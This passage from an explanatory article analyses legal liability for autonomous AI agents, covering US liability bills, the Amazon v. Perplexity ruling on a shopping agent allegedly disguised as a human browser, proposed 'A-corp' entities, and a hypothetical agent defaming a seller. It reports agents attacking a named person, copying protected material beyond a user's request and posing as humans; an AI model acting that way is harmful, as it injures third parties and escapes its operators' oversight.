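Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the law already offered some routes to liability, including negligence, product liability and rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. He thought criminal law would be harder to apply because it often requires proof of human intent. He recommended strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under that rule, a hospital whose systems an agent had shut down wouldn't have to prove intent. The rule wouldn't help the seller,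 who wasn't injured and whose radios weren't damaged.

OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to attend. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI had received the invitation only the previous Friday and was working with Congress on safety legislation.

Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. Hawley had said the plan would hold developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. That division makes sense because an operator can't retrain a model and a developer can't see every setting, but claimants would still have to prove recklessness.

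Other members of Congress have proposed wider changes. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is meant to help people sue an AI developer even if they aren't its customers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An earlier Senate bill, *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025), has separate sections on developers' liability, deployers' liability and unfair attempts to limit liability. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports experts' doubts that current US law covers rogue agents. If they are right, relying on lawsuits without changing the law would leave some victims with no legal claim.

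### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account when the customer asks it to. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that it had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser so that Amazon couldn't tell it from a human customer. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has the customer's permission and doesn't have to identify itself.

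A lower court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. In the court's view, the customer accesses the site through the agent. The judges also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

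Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. This decision, the latest reported, concerns only the temporary ban, and the underlying lawsuit can continue.

Rijo (2026) goes too far in concluding, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such agents. The judges were assessing Amazon's chances under computer hacking laws at an early stage, and a website can still use technical blocks or sue for breach of contract. The judges also did not have to decide whether an agent may pose as a human customer, because the ruling depended on who was accessing the site.

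The decision could expose ordinary operators to more lawsuits. If the customer is the one accessing the site, a website that objects to the agent's actions has a reason to sue the customer, who may not know how the agent works. The decision is less useful to OpenAI in LASST's case. No outside customer sent the agents to Hugging Face, so OpenAI can't pass responsibility to one.

### A company for every agent

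Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law will need to identify AI agents in two ways. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human who can answer for it, as banks have to know who owns an account. "Thick" identification tells one AI from another, so that a penalty falls on the system that caused the harm. They believe humans will supervise agents too loosely for penalties on humans alone to work.

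One proposal is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each official action would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace it to the owners, who could be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The AI managers would also have a reason to avoid causing harm, since paying damages would leave the A-corp with less money to spend on their goals.

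An A-corp would have made it much easier to find MJ Rathbun's operator. The agent used models from several companies and may have rewritten its own personality, so it is hard to say whether it was the same agent from one week to the next. That wouldn't matter with an A-corp, because the entity and its owner would stay the same.

But an agent can post an insult without a certificate. To prevent this, a forum would have to recognise uncertified agents and refuse them. The three authors accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates, but a careless hobbyist might ignore those too.

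Another difficulty is that an A-corp with $50 in its account can't pay the seller $20,000, and its owner might use it to avoid liability. Mukherjee and Chang describe an old version of this arrangement, in which Roman masters could give a slave a fund to trade with. Creditors could usually claim only up to the fund's value, unless the master had ordered the transaction. An A-corp for a public-facing agent would need a minimum deposit or insurance to be worth suing.

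The argument for thick identification also depends on agents protecting their resources and responding to penalties. Agents that manage money for years may come to do this, but it is harder to believe that the engineer's agent will, which runs every half hour to answer questions about valves.

### Reading fault from the agent's design

Mukherjee and Chang, by contrast, oppose giving AI systems legal personality. Their method organises evidence about the humans involved. Instead of asking the usual questions about intent, foresight and care, a court would examine how persistently an agent pursued a goal, what consequences it predicted and what safety measures it had. The court would then draw a graph linking the developer, anyone who retrained the model, the company that deployed it, the user and the agents, and use it to divide the blame.

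In one hypothetical case, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot starts several smaller agents, which copy huge amounts of protected material. The user didn't ask for the copying and couldn't supervise it, and the developer can say that the tool has many lawful uses. Both can use the agent's independence as a defence against liability.

Their method helps most in assessing safety measures. In MJ Rathbun's case, a court could see that the operator had protected their own data but let the agent publish without review. This is direct evidence of the operator's choices, and the court could use it without a theory of machine intent.

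Treating an agent's goals as evidence of its operator's intent is riskier, because a court could punish a careless person as if they were malicious. The agent MJ Rathbun looked purposeful when it searched Shambaugh's history and wrote a long attack, but that doesn't prove its operator wanted the attack. The court would need to trace the agent's goal back to something a human had done, such as writing the line about not backing down.

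Mukherjee and Chang's method also needs the agent's instructions and records, which the defendant usually holds. The seller could demand them during a lawsuit, but she would first have to know whom to sue. A-corps address that problem, and the method becomes useful once it is solved.

### Agents with no owner to sue

If the operator is unknown, the seller can sue a "John Doe" in California and ask the court to order the forum or the model provider to identify the operator. Courts there protect anonymous speech, so she would first have to produce enough evidence to support her defamation claim. She normally has only a year from publication to sue, which is a short time if each company's records lead to another company.

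An agent can keep posting after its operator dies, as long as the computer stays on and the operator's card pays for the model. In California, a claim can survive against a dead person's estate even if the damage happened after the death, so the seller might argue that the engineer was careless to leave the agent running without any way to stop it. But such claims generally expire a year after the death. If the agent first defamed her fourteen months after he died, the deadline could have passed before she had a claim. In England, defamation claims don't survive against an estate.

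She might have a stronger claim against a living person who knew about the agent. An executor who receives her complaint and leaves the agent running is making a new decision, and so is a relative who keeps paying the bill. An A-corp would also help, because it would outlive its owner, as an ordinary company does, and the owner's heirs could inherit it along with the duty to deal with her complaint.

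If nobody controls the agent any longer, there may be no one to compensate the person it harmed. The forum can still block it, and the model provider can close the account.

### The seller's case

Suppose the engineer is alive, his identity is known, and both he and the seller live in California. While he was asleep, his agent falsely accused her by name of dealing in stolen radios. He had no system for checking its posts.

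**The engineer.** Her strongest claim is against the engineer. Courts readily treat an accusation of handling stolen goods as damaging to a trader. She is a private person, so she needs to prove only that he was careless about the truth, and AB316 prevents him from arguing in defence that the agent acted on its own. He could reasonably argue that he didn't foresee the harm because the agent had answered questions harmlessly for months, but he had let it discuss named people without checking anything it wrote. If he apologises and removes the post in the morning, she may recover little, because few people saw it.

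Section 230 should defeat her claim against the forum, even if the moderators were slow to act. In an EU country, the forum would also be protected at first, but it could become liable if it ignored a clear notice.

Her claim against the model provider would probably fail, because she would have to show that the provider was at fault for one output it had no particular reason to notice. Product liability wouldn't help, since she has no physical injury or damaged property.

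Her best argument against the maker of OpenClaw is that the default settings made unsupervised posting too easy. The same objection about the kind of harm would apply, and the maker would reply that the engineer chose where the agent could post.

Fairly small changes to the facts could make a large difference:

| If this changed | Effect on the case |
|---|---|
| The engineer read the post, doubted it and left it up | Much stronger claim against him, even if the seller were a public figure |
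| The forum ran the agent itself | The forum becomes the operator and probably loses Section 230 protection |
| The provider had received detailed complaints about the same account and ignored them | Better evidence that the provider was careless, though it might still owe her no duty |
| The agent wrote only that her prices were "a disgrace" | Probably no defamation claim against anyone, because this is an opinion |
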